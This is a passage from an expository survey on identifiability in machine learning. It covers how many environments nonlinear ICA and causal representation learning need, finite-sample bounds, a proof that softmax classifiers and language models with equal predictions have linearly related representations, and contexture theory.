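When the mixing is linear, two contexts can be enough. In the first two contexts of set A, for example, the sources have variances (1, 1) and (4, 1). A learner can rescale the measurements so that the data from the first context form a round cloud, which leaves only a rotation unknown. After the same rescaling, the data from the second context form an ellipse whose long axis points along s₁. With d sources there are d axes, and the method works if no two have the same length, meaning that no two sources changed their variance by the same factor.

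If the mixing function is unrestricted, the number of contexts must grow with the number of sources. K contexts differ only in the probability density they assign to each point, which gives K − 1 ratios to compare. If there are more than K sources, the points that share all these ratios form surfaces of two or more dimensions. A smooth map can then rearrange the points within each surface without changing their distribution in any context. The rearranged variables are as independent as the true sources and fit the data equally well. Accordingly, Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, states that nonlinear ICA requires at least as many environments as sources.

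Montagna's own theorem recovers only the causal graph, which records which variables influence which, and needs only three environments, a base and two auxiliary ones. Each observed variable is a function of its causes and its own noise term, and the independent noise terms play the role of the sources. To find the graph, it is enough to know which noise terms affect which variables at a single point, whereas ICA has to undo the mixing everywhere. The 2025 proof assumes Gaussian noise. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that three environments also determine the noise terms.

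The example of height and weight explains how so few environments can do so much. Suppose height influences weight and not the reverse. Then the score z, the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less, is already the correct second source up to a reshaping, and a single town is enough to compute it. The other towns only have to establish that height comes first. Let x₂ be weight, s₂ its noise term, and p⁰ and pᵉ the densities in the base town and in auxiliary town e. Then

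∂/∂x₂ [log p⁰(x) − log pᵉ(x)] = (∂s₂/∂x₂) · ∂/∂s₂ [log p⁰(s₂) − log pᵉ(s₂)]

The factor ∂s₂/∂x₂ may depend on height, but it is the same in every town. Dividing the expression for the first auxiliary town by the one for the second cancels this factor and leaves a function of s₂ alone, which is independent of height. The corresponding ratio for height generally depends on weight. The learner can therefore test which ratio is independent of the other variable. It needs two auxiliary towns to form these ratios.

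In simulations with three environments, Montagna and Locatello's method inferred an order of the variables that ruled out about 10 per cent of the true causal links when there were 3 variables and about 30 per cent when there were 20. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order. The theorem assumes that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, and that every noise term changes in both auxiliary environments. It has little bearing on an image classifier, because a photograph's pixels do not cause one another.

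The problem is harder when the d hidden variables influence one another, even if the mixing is linear. If each environment intervenes on only one variable, the learner needs at least on the order of d environments. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) proves that in the worst case it needs on the order of d² if these interventions are "soft", meaning that they change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence.

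Intervening on several variables at once requires far fewer environments than intervening on one at a time. The condition is that, for every pair of variables, one environment changes only the first of the two and another changes only the second. One way to meet it is to number the variables in binary and use two environments for each digit, one that changes all variables with a 1 in that place and one that changes all those with a 0. A hundred variables need seven digits, so they need 14 environments. This matches the count of 2⌈log₂ d⌉ for d variables in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023).

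*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that a number of environments proportional to log d is enough, even when the learner does not know which variables each environment changed. The result also requires data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ for every variable. This is the two-context condition for linear ICA, applied to the noise terms.

### The cost of contexts that barely differ

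With unlimited data, any difference between the sources' variances, however small, is enough for linear ICA to separate them. With finite data, small differences make the sources harder to separate. In *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harder for linear mixtures of d Gaussian sources, with n data points spread over K environments.

They describe source j by its *signature*, the list of its variances pⱼ(1), …, pⱼ(K) across the environments, scaled to average 1. For each pair of sources they define

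Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − pⱼ(k))² / (pᵢ(k)·pⱼ(k))

This is the information that an average data point provides about whether the learner has mixed source i with source j. The *energy* of source j adds up the inverses over all other sources:

Eⱼ = Σ 1/Sᵢⱼ, with the sum running over all i ≠ j

The term comes from the mathematics of points that repel one another. A source has high energy when the signatures of other sources are close to its own. The next table gives three examples with two sources and three environments. The first row is set A and the last is set B, both after scaling.

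| Signature of s₁ | Signature of s₂ | S₁₂ | E₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| (1.1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 1.1, 1) | 0.027 | 37 |
| (0.43, 0.86, 1.71) | (0.43, 0.86, 1.71) | 0 | infinite |

Bi and colleagues measure the error for source j by the squared sine of the angle between its true direction in the rescaled data and the closest estimated one. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for a useless one. They prove that in the worst case the expected error is at least

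c · Eⱼ / (n + Eⱼ)

where c depends only on how extreme the variances may be. The bound covers every method that returns a rotation, even one that knows the signatures in advance. When n is much smaller than Eⱼ, the bound stays close to c, so no method can recover the source reliably. When n is much larger, the bound falls in proportion to Eⱼ/n. The sources in the second row of the table therefore need about 56 times as much data as those in the first row to reach the same bound. Bi and colleagues also construct a method whose error is at most a constant times Eⱼ/n once n passes a threshold, so for large samples the energy determines the best achievable error up to a constant.

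How fast the energy grows with the number of sources, d, depends on the dimension of the space containing their signatures. Each signature averages 1, so K environments give K − 1 dimensions. With two environments, the signatures are d points on a line. If they are evenly spaced, neighbours are about 1/d apart, and the inverse square of that distance gives an energy of order d². With three environments, the energy is of order d log d. With four, the points fill a three-dimensional body, and neighbours are about d^(−1/3) apart. The nearest sources contribute only about d^(2/3), but the many distant ones bring the total to order d.

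| Environments | Data needed, at least | With d = 100 | Proved to be enough | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d² | 10,000 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | d log d | 460 | d² | 10,000 |
| 4 | d | 100 | d^(5/3) | 2,150 |
| About log d, with well-separated signatures | d | 100 | d log d | 460 |

These figures show how the minimum sample size grows with the number of sources. They leave out constants that the theorems do not specify, so 100 data points may not be enough for 100 sources. Going from 100 sources to 200 multiplies the minimum by about 4 with two environments, 2.3 with three and 2 with four.

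The true requirement is probably closer to the lower figures. In simulations with four environments, Bi and colleagues increased the number of sources from 27 to 1,000. The number of data points needed per source to reach an average error of 0.1 rose 1.4-fold, while the proved threshold would have risen 11-fold.

For nonlinear mixing, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* derives that the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to a measure of context diversity. In the paper's simulations, however, more data hardly reduced the error.

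### Dimension matters more than number

The growth law depends on the dimension of the space the signatures occupy. The number of environments matters only because it limits that dimension. Suppose a laboratory records brain activity at eight doses of one drug, and each source's variance changes with the dose in proportion to its sensitivity. The doses provide eight environments, but each source is described by a single number, its sensitivity, so all the signatures lie on a line. Two sources with similar sensitivities are hard to separate at any dose, and the energy grows as d², just as it does with two environments. Adding a second and a third drug would give each source a second and a third number. Beyond three dimensions, more variety doesn't change the order of growth of the average energy.

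Bi and colleagues tested this by simulating eight environments with 1,600 data points per source. As the number of sources rose from 8 to 256, the average error increased from 0.055 to 0.68 when the signatures lay on a line, but stayed nearly constant when they filled three or seven dimensions.

The error depends on the whole arrangement of signatures, not just on the closest pair. Bi and colleagues simulated two arrangements with the same smallest Sᵢⱼ. One had 3.8 times the average energy of the other, and its error was 4.1 times as large. The worst source can also have much higher energy than the average. With randomly chosen signatures and four environments, the average energy is of order d, but the energy of the worst source is of order d^(4/3), or about 460 for 100 sources. Adding a fifth environment reduces the worst source's energy to order d.

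A learning method can also fail to use all the variety in its training environments. A common shortcut combines the covariance matrices from all environments into one weighted sum and uses that sum to separate the sources. This reduces each source's signature to a single number, so the sources again differ along only one dimension. With eight environments and 400 data points per source, the shortcut's error grew from 0.47 to 0.84 as sources were added, while the error of methods that used all the matrices jointly stayed close to the theoretical prediction.

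Bi and colleagues also compared separately fitted models on real data. They used brain scans from 813 people, with seven tasks and rest as the environments, and fitted 200 components to separate groups. With 50 people per group, a component's energy was a good predictor of how much its two versions disagreed (rank correlation 0.84). The theory was much worse at predicting the size of the disagreement, which averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 400 people per group, against a prediction of 0.12. The disagreement levelled off as the groups grew, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain it. The fitting algorithm had also not fully converged.

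Eight stretches of rest gave about the same energies as the seven tasks plus rest. So contexts that look more varied to an experimenter may not separate the sources any better.

### What too few contexts still determine

A learner can still recover groups of sources with fewer contexts than the full theorem requires. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (Sun, Ng and colleagues, 2024) studies nonlinear ICA with contexts that arrive one after another. Between contexts, m of the sources change their distribution and the rest stay constant. With m + 1 sufficiently different contexts, the learner can separate the changing sources as a group from the constant ones, but its features may mix the changing sources with one another. With 2m + 1 contexts, it can recover each changing source individually, which also requires each of them to take at least three different distributions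 across the contexts.

Two networks trained on an intermediate number of contexts would therefore match in their groups of features, but not necessarily in any single feature. The changing sources in one network could be computed from the corresponding group of features in the other.

Sun and colleagues trained a model on 15 contexts in sequence, with four changing sources and four constant ones. The average correlation between the recovered and true changing sources rose until the ninth context and then levelled off. The theory's figure for four changing sources is also nine (2·4 + 1). In a second experiment with two changing sources, the correlation was 0.78 with three contexts, 0.87 with five, 0.89 with seven and 0.88 with nine. Both results fit the theory, but they come from small simulations designed to meet its assumptions.

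An additional context can also make one source harder to recover. Suppose only s₁ changes between the first two contexts, and both s₁ and s₂ change in the third. After two contexts, the changing group contains only s₁, so the learner recovers it individually. After the third, the group contains both sources, and three contexts are too few to separate them. In a simulation of this case, a model that learned the contexts in order and protected what it had already learned reached a correlation of 0.79 for s₁, compared with 0.68 for a model trained on all three at once. The first two contexts still provide enough information to isolate s₁, but joint training does not use the fact that only one source changed between them.

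### What can replace contexts

Assumptions about the mixing function can reduce the number of contexts needed, sometimes to one. One such assumption is sparsity, which means that each measurement depends on only a few sources. Suppose three people talk in a room with three microphones. Microphone A picks up speakers 1 and 3, B picks up 1 and 2, and C picks up 2 and 3. A and B share only speaker 1, B and C share only speaker 2, and A and C share only speaker 3. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) proves that one context is enough, under some technical conditions, if each source is the only one shared by some set of measurements. The learner has to choose the sparsest mixing function that fits the data. False solutions such as rotations fit equally well, but they make the measurements depend on more sources.

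This works even for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, which can otherwise be recovered from a single context only up to a rotation. It fails if every observed signal that contains one source also contains a second.

Lachapelle and colleagues study another substitute, *additive decoders*, which build a picture as a sum of parts, each with its own group of latent variables. If the parts are sufficiently nonlinear functions of their latents, the learner can recover each group, although not necessarily the variables within it. The latents do not have to be independent. But a sum cannot describe one object hiding part of another, because what the hidden object contributes to the picture depends on where the other object is.

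*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where there are no contexts and the mixing is not sparse enough to single out every source. Given two sets of measurements that each depend on some of the latent variables, the learner can separate the latents that affect both sets from those that affect only one, and the latents exclusive to the first set from those exclusive to the second. In the microphone example, comparing A with B separates speaker 1, whom both pick up, from speakers 2 and 3. If the measurements depend on sufficiently diverse combinations of latents, such comparisons isolate every latent variable. As with sparse mixing, the learner has to favour solutions with few dependencies.

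Other restrictions achieve less. *Independent mechanism analysis* requires that, at every point, changes in different sources move the measurements in perpendicular directions. This rules out the percentile construction that produced the false sources in the height and weight example, but Forré notes that nobody has shown that it fully identifies the sources on its own.

None of these theorems gives the number of contexts a large language model would need. Applying one would require knowing how many hidden variables underlie text and which passages share a context, and the mixing would have to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If the lesson from the linear Gaussian case carries over, counting sources of text would also be misleading, because a thousand websites that differ only in formality might separate the hidden variables no better than two such websites would.

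## Classifiers and language models: the proof that equal predictions force linearly related representations

The theorems of nonlinear ICA show that the hidden sources behind the data can be recovered, but only under assumptions about those sources that nobody can check for photographs or text. A simpler theorem for classifiers and language models requires no assumptions about hidden sources. If two networks assign the same probabilities to a sufficiently varied set of outputs, their representations are linearly equivalent.

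### The model class

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) for every model that uses the *softmax* formula from the first section, p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all candidate outputs y′.

Many kinds of network have this form.

| Network | Input x | Candidate outputs | Where g(y) comes from |
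|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A photograph | A fixed list of labels | The label's weights in the final layer |
| GPT-2 | A passage | The whole vocabulary | A lookup table of tokens |
| BERT, a language model that fills in gaps | A passage with some tokens blanked out | The whole vocabulary | A lookup table of tokens |
| Contrastive predictive coding | Part of an image | The true missing part and some decoys | A second network that reads the candidate |

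Contrastive predictive coding learns from images without labels. In the version Roeder and colleagues tested, the network is given a patch from the top half of a photograph and has to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same photograph from among patches of other photographs. Each output is a piece of an image, so the number of possible outputs is practically unlimited.

In each case f(x) is the representation just before the final scores, and the theorem does not cover earlier layers. Because f and g can be any functions, the two networks may differ in depth and design. However, the networks must have the same candidate outputs and, in the basic version of the theorem, representations of the same width. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, is not in this class because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

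### The diversity condition and the proof

The representation has dimension M, so f(x) and g(y) each have M entries. We choose one output y₀ as a reference, called the *pivot*, and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) for the difference between the unembedding of y and the pivot's. Only these differences affect the predictions, because adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the scores for an input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

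The diversity condition has two parts, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state as follows:

- the embeddings f(x) of the inputs that occur in the data span the whole M-dimensional space;
- the differences g₀(y) also span the whole space.

The second part requires at least M + 1 outputs, because M differences are needed and the pivot does not supply one.

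Now suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for every input and output, and that the first model meets the diversity condition. The theorem states that there is an invertible matrix A such that, for all x and y,

f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ g₀′(y)

The proof needs only linear algebra. This version follows Roeder and colleagues and the restatement by Nielsen and colleagues in their 2025 paper.

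First, take the logarithm of the probabilities. Since they are equal,

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x)

where Z(x) and Z′(x) are the sums in the denominators. These sums are awkward because they involve every output at once.

Second, subtract the same equation for the pivot. The sums do not depend on y, so they cancel:

f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y)

Both sides now equal log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), the log of the ratio of y's probability to the pivot's.

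Third, choose M outputs whose differences g₀(y) are linearly independent. Make these differences the columns of an M-by-M matrix L, and make the second model's differences for the same outputs the columns of L′. The M equations become one:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

Fourth, L is invertible because its columns are independent. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same linear map relates the two representations for every input.

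Fifth, A must be invertible. We can choose M inputs whose embeddings f(x) are linearly independent. If A were not invertible, it would send every f′(x) into a space of fewer than M dimensions, and these M embeddings could not be independent.

Finally, substituting A f′(x) for f(x) in the second step gives f′(x)·Aᵀg₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every x. The vectors f′(x) span the whole space too, so Aᵀg₀(y) = g₀′(y), which is the claim about the unembeddings.

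Roeder and colleagues assumed that both L and L′ are invertible. The later proof shows that only one model needs to meet the condition, since the other then meets it too. Conversely, two models related by such a matrix A always make the same predictions, as the first section showed.

The argument resembles the short proof for order-1 sources in nonlinear ICA, which also subtracts a reference context and inverts a matrix. Here M + 1 outputs are enough for M dimensions, just as n + 1 contexts were enough for n sources in that proof.

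### A representation with two dimensions

For example, suppose the toy network A from the first section, which has one unit for animal or vehicle and one for size, has to label each photograph "animal", "vehicle" or "large". The unembeddings of these words are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). With "vehicle" as the pivot, the differences are g₀(animal) = (2, 0) and g₀(large) = (1, 1). These are linearly independent, so the model meets the condition.

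| Photograph | Network A | log p(animal)/p(vehicle) | log p(large)/p(vehicle) | Corners swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −1) | 4 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| horse | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | (2, −1) |
| bicycle | (−2, −1) | −4 | −3 | (−2, −1) |
| bus | (−2, 1) | −4 | −1 | (−2, 1) |

The predictions and the unembeddings together determine each embedding. For the horse, the two log ratios give 2f₁ = 4 and f₁ + f₂ = 3, so its embedding must be (2, 1). If a second network makes the same predictions with different unembeddings, its embedding satisfies a different pair of linear equations with the same right-hand sides, and is therefore a linear function of the first network's embedding.

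The stretched network, whose second coordinate is four times as large, makes the same predictions if its unembedding for "large" is (0, 0.25). The network with swapped corners cannot make these predictions with any unembeddings. To match the last log ratio for the cat and the horse, it would need a difference vector (a, b) with 2a + b = 1 and 2a − b = 3. The only solution is (1, −1), which gives −1 for the bicycle instead of −3.

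If the word "large" is removed, only one difference remains, g(animal) − g(vehicle) = (2, 0), so only the first coordinate of the embedding affects the predictions. Network A and the network with swapped corners now predict the same probabilities for all four photographs, although no linear map connects them. A third network could set the second coordinate to zero everywhere, or let it follow the brightness of the photograph, without changing the predictions. A researcher who found the size direction in network A would therefore have no reason to expect it in the others, and no amount of data about animals and vehicles would change that.

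A third output does not help if its unembedding lies on the line through the other two. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) give an example in *All or None* with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These differ only in the second coordinate, so the first coordinate of an embedding does not affect the predictions. The researchers construct a second model by adding a cosine wave to that first coordinate, which bends the arrangement of the embeddings.

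They also prove that when the condition fails, equal predictions still force the parts of the two models' embeddings that can affect the scores to be related by an invertible linear map. The rest of each embedding may differ arbitrarily. With only "animal" and "vehicle", the part that can affect the scores is the first coordinate. This version of the theorem also covers representations of different widths, because equal predictions guarantee that the parts that can affect the scores have the same dimension.

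Researchers use *linear probes*, which compute weighted sums of a representation's coordinates, to read information out of the representation. Suppose a linear probe on a language model's embedding of a passage predicts how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. If the probe uses only the part of the embedding that affects the scores, every model with the same predictions has such a probe. Such a linear property therefore holds in all models that make the same predictions or in none, as the title of Marconato and colleagues' paper indicates.

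### Which real models meet the condition

K outputs give at most K − 1 independent differences, so when M > K − 1, at least M − (K − 1) directions are free.

| Network | Dimensions M | Outputs K | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 768 | about 50,000 | 0 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) trained on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,049 |
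| CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer | 64 | 10 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier with a two-dimensional representation | 2 | 10 | 0 |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two ImageNet networks classify the same photographs into the same classes, but only the vision transformer can meet the condition, because its last layer is narrower. Whether a set of labels is varied enough therefore depends on the network as well as the labels.

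The 64-unit case matches the classifiers in which Kornblith and colleagues found about ten shared directions. If two such classifiers made identical predictions, the theorem would guarantee at most nine. The theorem doesn't strictly apply because their predictions differed, but the closeness of the two numbers is suggestive. The last row describes the networks that placed trucks next to different classes. They had more than enough outputs, but their predictions were only approximately equal.

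A language model's vocabulary is always large enough to supply the M + 1 unembeddings the proof needs. Roeder and colleagues add that networks start from random weights, and that the chance of M + 1 random unembeddings giving exactly dependent differences is zero. But training could still leave these differences almost dependent. The inverse of L would then have very large entries, and two models with slightly different predictions could have very different representations.

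### Variety of outputs and variety of inputs

In this theorem, whether predictions determine the representation depends on how varied the outputs are. The inputs must also be varied enough for the embeddings to span the space. Beyond that, adding more inputs extends the range of inputs over which the models' representations match, but does not make the match any stricter.

The equation f(x) = A f′(x) holds for exactly the inputs on which the two models agree. Suppose two language models were trained only on English and make the same predictions for every English passage. Their predictions for a Finnish passage may still differ, and if they do, the matrix A that relates their representations of English will not relate their representations of that passage. Roeder and colleagues therefore require agreement only on combinations of inputs and outputs that have positive probability in the data.

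The theorem also does not apply when two corpora imply different predictions. After the words "The patient was", a model trained on hospital records should assign different probabilities to the next word than one trained on novels. Their representations might still be linearly related, for instance because both corpora describe the same world, but the proof gives no reason to expect this. The theorem therefore supports only part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which also covers models trained on different data and with different objectives.

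The theorem also does not cover models with different vocabularies. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to the tokens two vocabularies share, but they do not prove it. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compares such models empirically. For each of ten language models, Picozzi used a standard distance to compare the next-token distributions for pairs of passages, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for these distances and 0.61 for distances between last-layer activations. The lower correlation for activations is consistent with the theorem, because linearly equivalent representations need not have the same distances between passages.

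### How closely trained networks approach the theorem

Two networks would make equal predictions if each could represent the true distribution of the data exactly and training found the best fit. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why language models fall short of this. A representation of fixed width may be too small to express the true distribution. Softmax also gives every continuation a positive probability, even though some sequences never occur in real text. When predictions are only close, there is less reason to expect linearly related representations.

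Roeder and colleagues ran three experiments to test how closely trained networks approach the linear relation in the proof. The first satisfied every assumption. A small network labelled points on a plane with 18 classes, though three would have been enough for a two-dimensional representation. Two networks of the same design then learned to predict the labels from different random starts. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

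They then trained pairs of networks by contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 64-dimensional representations. Linear similarity rose during training, and it was higher with more data and more hidden units, which they varied from 64 to 8,192. All three changes should bring the networks' predictions closer to the true distribution, and therefore to each other.

Finally, they compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. However, the four models have different widths, so the comparison tests Marconato and colleagues' later extension of the theorem rather than the original.

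### Linking the representation to hidden variables

Linear identifiability relates two networks' representations only to each other. Showing that a representation reflects the process that generated the data requires an assumption about that process.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ordinary classifier trained to the lowest possible cross-entropy (the average negative log probability of the correct label) represents each input by a linear function of the hidden vector z that generated it. This vector might describe an object's position, size and colour, and the proof assumes it has length 1. It also assumes that each class c has its own unit vector v_c, and that the hidden vectors of that class cluster around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. Finally,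 there must be enough classes, with class vectors pointing in sufficiently different directions, and no two hidden vectors may produce the same input.

Bayes' rule shows why. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class c given the hidden vector is

p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z)

This is the softmax formula again, with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembedding, so the true process belongs to the model class. A network that predicts the true probabilities makes the same predictions as this true model, so its representation must be linearly equivalent to z.

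This result also applies to two classifiers trained with entirely different labels, which the basic theorem cannot relate because they have no outputs in common. If both sets of labels satisfy the assumptions for the same hidden vectors, both classifiers recover z up to a linear map, so their representations are linearly related.

In simulations with five hidden dimensions, a linear function of the representation explained 97.5 per cent of the variation in z with 10 classes and 99.8 per cent with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 classes. But having more than M + 1 classes did not guarantee such a close fit. The linear function explained 82.1 per cent of the variation with 100 classes and 20 hidden dimensions, and 65.5 per cent with very tight clusters in five dimensions.

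Reizinger and colleagues also tested images with known properties that were not in the labels. In one collection of computer-generated scenes, they trained a network to recognise an object's category. A linear rule could then predict the object's size from the network's representation with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. For real photographs, linear rules recovered most of the human-annotated properties significantly more often than chance. The photograph results are weaker support because the annotated properties are probably not the true hidden variables.

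*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves, without requiring hidden variables, that the distance between two tokens' unembeddings in a language model reflects how similar the passages are in which the tokens occur, provided the tokens are frequent and the predictions are accurate. Intuitively, if two tokens have the same unembedding, the model must give them equal probabilities after every passage. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the rank correlation between unembedding distances and distances between the tokens' passages was 0.79. The proven bounds on this relationship also depend on how evenly the representation is scaled, because predictions alone do not determine the distances between unembeddings.

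Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, go further and assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a passage and its next token. The concepts take discrete values and may influence one another in any way. Let c₁, c₂, … be all the possible combinations of values. The theorem states that

f(x) ≈ A·(log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …) + b

for some matrix A and vector b. The representation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to each combination after reading the passage.

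Besides diversity, this requires three assumptions. First, the passage and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. Second, the token must hardly change the log probabilities of the concepts once the passage is known. Third, the tokens used in the proof must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts when considered without the passage. The third assumption is awkward because the entries of A depend on how these probabilities differ between tokens. The closer the assumption is to being true, the less information the tokens give about the concepts the representation is supposed to encode.

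The number of combinations also grows very fast. Twenty concepts with two values each have over a million. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the combinations with the individual concepts, which reduces the list to 40 log probabilities. This requires the passage alone to almost determine every concept, which is a strong assumption for short or ambiguous text.

Even then, the theorem describes the representations only as a mixture of concepts. Many different sets of concepts can reproduce the same representations, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. To choose among them, *Concept Component Analysis* also assumes that only a few concepts are active in any passage. Two models with linearly equivalent representations contain the same mixture, but a researcher cannot separate it into concepts from that equivalence alone.

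## Contexture theory: which features a given kind of context selects

The theorem for classifiers and language models guarantees that models with equal predictions have linearly related representations. It does not establish which properties of the inputs those representations contain, or what happens when a network is too small to predict everything correctly. *Contexture theory* answers both questions for a large class of training methods. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Contextures*, and Zhai (2025) extends it to mixtures of contexts in a doctoral thesis with the same title.

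### The operator and its spectrum

Each training example pairs an input X with a context A. An *encoder* is a network that turns the input into d numbers, called features. The theory ranks all possible features of the input by how well the context predicts them.

For any feature f with mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, we can compute its average over all the inputs that occur with a particular context. If this average varies a lot across contexts, the context predicts the feature well. The variance of the average, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the feature's variance that the context explains.

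Let μ₁ be the feature with the largest explained share, μ₂ the one with the largest share among features uncorrelated with μ₁, and so on. These are the *singular functions* of the expectation operator T, which turns a function g of the context into a function of the input:

(Tg)(x) = E[g(A) | x]

For example, if g is 1 for the label "animal" and 0 for every other label, then (Tg)(x) is the probability that photograph x has the label "animal". The singular functions break the association between inputs and contexts into separate terms:

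P(x, a) / (P(x)·P(a)) = 1 + s₁μ₁(x)ν₁(a) + s₂μ₂(x)ν₂(a) + …

The left side is how much more often x and a occur together than they would by chance. Each μᵢ has a corresponding function of the context, νᵢ, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … lie between 0 and 1. The explained share of μᵢ is sᵢ², and the list of these shares is the context's *spectrum*.

An encoder *learns the contexture* if its d features span the same space as the singular functions μ₁, …, μ_d. Each singular function must be a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, but the features need not be the singular functions.

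One of the training objectives in Zhai's thesis shows why training selects these functions. It trains one encoder for inputs and another for contexts to minimise the average squared distance between their outputs on matching pairs. The input encoder's features must be uncorrelated and have variance 1, since otherwise both encoders could reach zero error by outputting the same constant. For any input encoder, the best output for a context is the average of the features over the inputs that occur with it. Each feature then adds an error equal to the share of its variance that the context does not explain. With d features, the total error is d minus the sum of the explained shares, so the best encoder uses the d functions with the largest shares.

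Zhai and colleagues prove similar results for several common methods, and the thesis adds the pairing of images with text:

| Method | Input | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A photograph | Its label |
| Contrastive learning | A photograph | A cropped or recoloured copy |
| Denoising autoencoder | A photograph | A corrupted copy |
| Image–text matching | A photograph | Its caption |
| Graph embedding | A node | A neighbouring node |

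The loss function sometimes changes the ranking. For example, ordinary classification gives more weight to features that distinguish large classes. All the proofs concern squared-error and related losses. Zhai leaves the extension to cross-entropy, which most classifiers and language models use, as an open problem.

### Why encoders trained on the same context agree

The leading functions depend only on how often inputs and contexts occur together, not on the architecture of the encoder. If two encoders with d features both learn the contexture, their features span the same space, so their representations are linearly equivalent (up to a shift of origin). Zhai and colleagues use this to argue that large networks become alike because a larger network can approximate the leading functions more closely. Unlike Huh and colleagues, they argue that the shared representation reflects people's choice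 of contexts as well as the world.

To test this, they used a table of measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish. The context of each animal was one of its 30 nearest neighbours in the table. For this context they could compute the first 128 singular functions exactly and compare them with what neural networks learned. At the best width and depth, the canonical correlation score reached about 0.9. Wider networks scored lower, which they attribute to wider networks being harder to train.

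This prediction of agreement requires a *spectral gap* at the encoder's size:

s_d > s_{d+1}

Without a gap, several functions tie for the last place in the encoder, so different encoders can fill it with different functions and reach the same loss.

In classification, the spectrum may have no gap at the encoder's number of features. With ten equally common classes and no ambiguous photographs, the label fully explains nine uncorrelated features and nothing else, so the spectrum is nine ones followed by zeros, and its only gap comes after the ninth value. If an encoder has more than nine features, the labels do not determine the extra ones, as in the softmax theorem. A two-feature encoder could use any two of the directions in a nine-dimensional space, since all of them are equally good. That fits the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers that placed trucks next to different classes, although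 those networks were trained with cross-entropy.

A gap at d fixes the space but not the individual features, and common objectives recover only the space. *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the objective can recover each singular function, up to scale and sign, if all the singular values differ. For instance, the objective can require the first feature to do as well as possible alone, the first two to do as well as possible together, and so on.

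### How strongly the context should depend on the input

The spectrum reflects how strongly inputs and contexts are associated. Every share is 0 if the context is independent of the input, and 1 if the context is an exact copy of it. In both cases all features have equal shares, so the context selects none over the others and there is no gap at any size.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a moderate association is best, mainly because it yields more useful features. They call a task *compatible* with a context if one can predict its answers well from the context, and prove that encoders that learn the contexture have the lowest worst-case error on such tasks. Few tasks are compatible if the association is weak. If it is strong, many features have large shares, including ones that change abruptly between similar inputs, so the encoder has to be larger and needs more data.

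They also devised a score that rates a context from its spectrum alone, and compared it with prediction errors for 140 contexts on each of 28 datasets. The median correlation was 0.59, but it was negative on four datasets. The best strength also depends on the task. The weakest of three contexts gave the lowest error on the abalone data, where a few leading functions captured most of what the task required. The strongest of three did best on a task with handwritten digits.

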